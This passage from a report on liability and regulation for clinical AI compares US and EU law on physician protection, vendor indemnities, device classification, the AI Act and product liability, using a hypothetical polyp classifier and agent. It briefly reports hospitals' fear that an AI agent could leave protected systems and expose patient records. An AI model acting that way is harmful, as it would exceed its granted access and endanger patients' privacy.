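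In November 2026, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended, Bettelheim reports. Instead of suing the doctor for malpractice, the patient would claim against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly against a health system that required the product. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. These are proposals, and the AMA's members would benefit from them.

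A liability shield with the words "as intended" might not protect a doctor who had done everything the hospital asked. In the version of the polyp case where every component meets its specification, the classifier's developer assumed that doctors would still remove every polyp. A doctor who leaves one in place is therefore not using the classifier as its developer intended, even if the hospital's instructions allow it and the doctor has never seen the developer's documents.

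### Contracts and indemnities

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the October framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's legal losses. For example, if a court orders a vendor to pay a patient $600,000 and a hospital to pay $400,000, but the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, the hospital ends up paying the full $1 million.

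A contract clause that passes a vendor's losses to its customers doesn't change the amount the patient receives, but it gives the vendor less financial reason to correct a fault, and the customers usually can't correct it themselves. The clause can therefore undo an allocation of liability that a court or legislature had designed to encourage safety.

NSO advises hospitals to use a "buyer's market" to bargain for an indemnity from the developer, proof of adequate insurance, information for monitoring the tool, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the developer's terms of use will not apply. The insurance matters because an indemnity from a small company with no money is worth very little. A large hospital group may well get these terms, but a clinic with three doctors probably won't. Indemnity clauses can also slow the patient's case. Cohen told Medical Brief that the parties may blame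 one another and then bring separate lawsuits over who indemnifies whom.

Hospitals and developers have not agreed on a general rule for who is liable. Anderson describes "a standoff" between many health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will be responsible for agents and who will control them. He told Tanner that hospitals are deeply concerned about agents in high-risk uses and fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. Responsibility and control are hard to negotiate separately because each side controls part of the system. The hospital decides which records and tools the agent can use, while the laboratory may be able to change its language model overnight.

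Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well their systems work, because hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in opaque systems. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals and has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that this may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some shared liability, and that Utah was considering such an arrangement. The pilot is a useful precedent because an insurer agreed to cover an AI company for a clinical task. But renewals are fairly easy to insure, since another prescriber has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually taken it before.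 An insurer that covered a polyp agent would have to estimate losses from cancers that might appear many years later.

### When software counts as a medical device in the United States

Liability rules apply after someone is harmed, unlike device rules, which apply before a product reaches patients. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026) calls AI regulation in the United States a "patchwork", in which most of the rules apply to every sector and do not mention healthcare. The FDA oversees software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device.

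Congress excluded some software for clinical decision support from that definition in 2016. To qualify for the exclusion, a program must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or similar equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional.
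4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A polyp classifier fails the first condition because it analyses images, so it is a device however clearly it explains its output. A program that reads a pathologist's written report and suggests a date for the next colonoscopy could meet all four conditions. In January 2026, the FDA's revised decision-support guidance relaxed its approach to programs that offer a single recommendation, but the condition about images is in the statute, so the agency can't remove it through guidance.

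The agent in the polyp case falls between these two examples. If it crops the image before calling the classifier, it processes a medical image and fails the first condition. An agent that received only the classifier's label and wrote a note would have a better argument that it meets the first condition. It would probably still fail the fourth, because a doctor who sees "hyperplastic" and a recommendation to leave the polyp can't review the basis for either.

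Under American law, whether joining a cleared classifier to an uncleared agent creates a new device depends on what the combination is for and who supplies it. Clearance covers a particular product and intended use, and a manufacturer generally needs a new clearance to make a major change to that use. For example, if the FDA cleared a classifier to assist doctors who will send every polyp to a pathologist, that clearance would not cover a company selling it with an agent that recommends leaving polyps in place, because that is a different purpose. If the combined product also has non-device functions, the FDA can consider how they affect the safety of the device functions.

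The law is less clear when a hospital itself connects the agent to the classifier and uses the result only on its own patients. Device regulation focuses on companies that distribute products, and federal law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for purposes other than its official one. The hospital may therefore not need a regulator's approval, but it can still be sued for negligence and would have no regulatory decision to show a jury. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework.

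### Device and AI rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, so even a program that only gives text advice about a particular patient can qualify. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case about prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program can be a medical device even if it does not act on the human body. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

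The regulation is also more explicit about combinations. If a company sells a system that includes a device without the required CE mark, or combines devices in a way that doesn't fit their original purposes, the whole system counts as a device and needs its own assessment. This would apply to a vendor that combined an approved polyp classifier with an unapproved agent. A hospital that builds a device for its own use can avoid some requirements, but it must justify why no product on the market meets its patients' needs.

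The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. The system must record events automatically, and a person must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. This person should also be aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions. A hospital must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is too short for the polyp case, where the consequences may not appear for ten years.

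None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, they apply from 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the device rules, so the duties may change again before they apply.

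### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Under both, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, which the old one left in doubt.

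Software can also be a component. If a defective classifier makes a larger product defective, the patient can recover the full amount from the manufacturer of either one. The two companies then divide the cost between themselves, and neither can exclude its liability to the patient by contract. The classifier's manufacturer has a defence if the defect came from the larger product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A company that sold an agent with a classifier from a public library, like the one in MedRAX, would therefore be solely liable for that classifier.

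The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
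4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that they are likely.
5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

A wrong label does not prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and people can't expect a classifier to be right about every polyp. If its "not adenoma" labels were wrong far more often than the company had promised, that would be much stronger evidence of a defect. The court can also consider how the product was likely to affect connected products or be affected by them. This matters when the agent and the classifier each work as promised but are unsafe in combination.

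The directive covers manufacturers and suppliers of products, so claims about a doctor's treatment remain under each country's own law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier. A hospital could count as a manufacturer if it built the agent itself. In *Veedfald*, a Danish case from 2001, the Court of Justice held that a public hospital could be liable as the producer of a fluid it had made and used to prepare a donor kidney. The court was interpreting the old directive, but its reasoning might extend to an agent.

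### The polyp case under both systems

The table gives the most promising claim for four of the faults discussed earlier, assuming that the patient develops cancer from the missed adenoma and that every product involved is recent enough to fall under the new directive.

| Fault | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crops out the part of the image that shows the adenoma | Malpractice by the doctor; a defective agent, if the court treats software as a product | A defective agent, without proof of carelessness |
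| The classifier is much less accurate on small polyps than its developer stated | Malpractice by the doctor; a design or warning claim against the classifier's developer | A defective classifier, against its manufacturer or the manufacturer of the combined product |
| The note advises removal and the doctor approves it unread | Malpractice by the doctor, for which an employer also answers | Malpractice under national law |
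| Every component works as promised, but the hospital combines them unsafely | Negligence by the hospital, and possibly malpractice by the doctor | Negligence by the hospital under national law, or a product claim if it counts as a manufacturer |

The two systems differ most in the first two rows. An American patient would probably begin by suing the doctor, because the rules for that claim are familiar and it doesn't require access to the software. The doctor could then try to shift some of the loss to the companies. In the EU, the patient could sue a manufacturer directly and ask the court to order disclosure of the log and the test results. If the log recorded the cropped image, the patient might be able to establish the defect quickly.

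European patients also have longer to sue. The right to claim under the new directive normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Within that period, the patient has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A patient whose cancer appeared in the ninth year could still sue the manufacturer, whereas in Illinois or Georgia the time for a malpractice claim would normally have run out years earlier.
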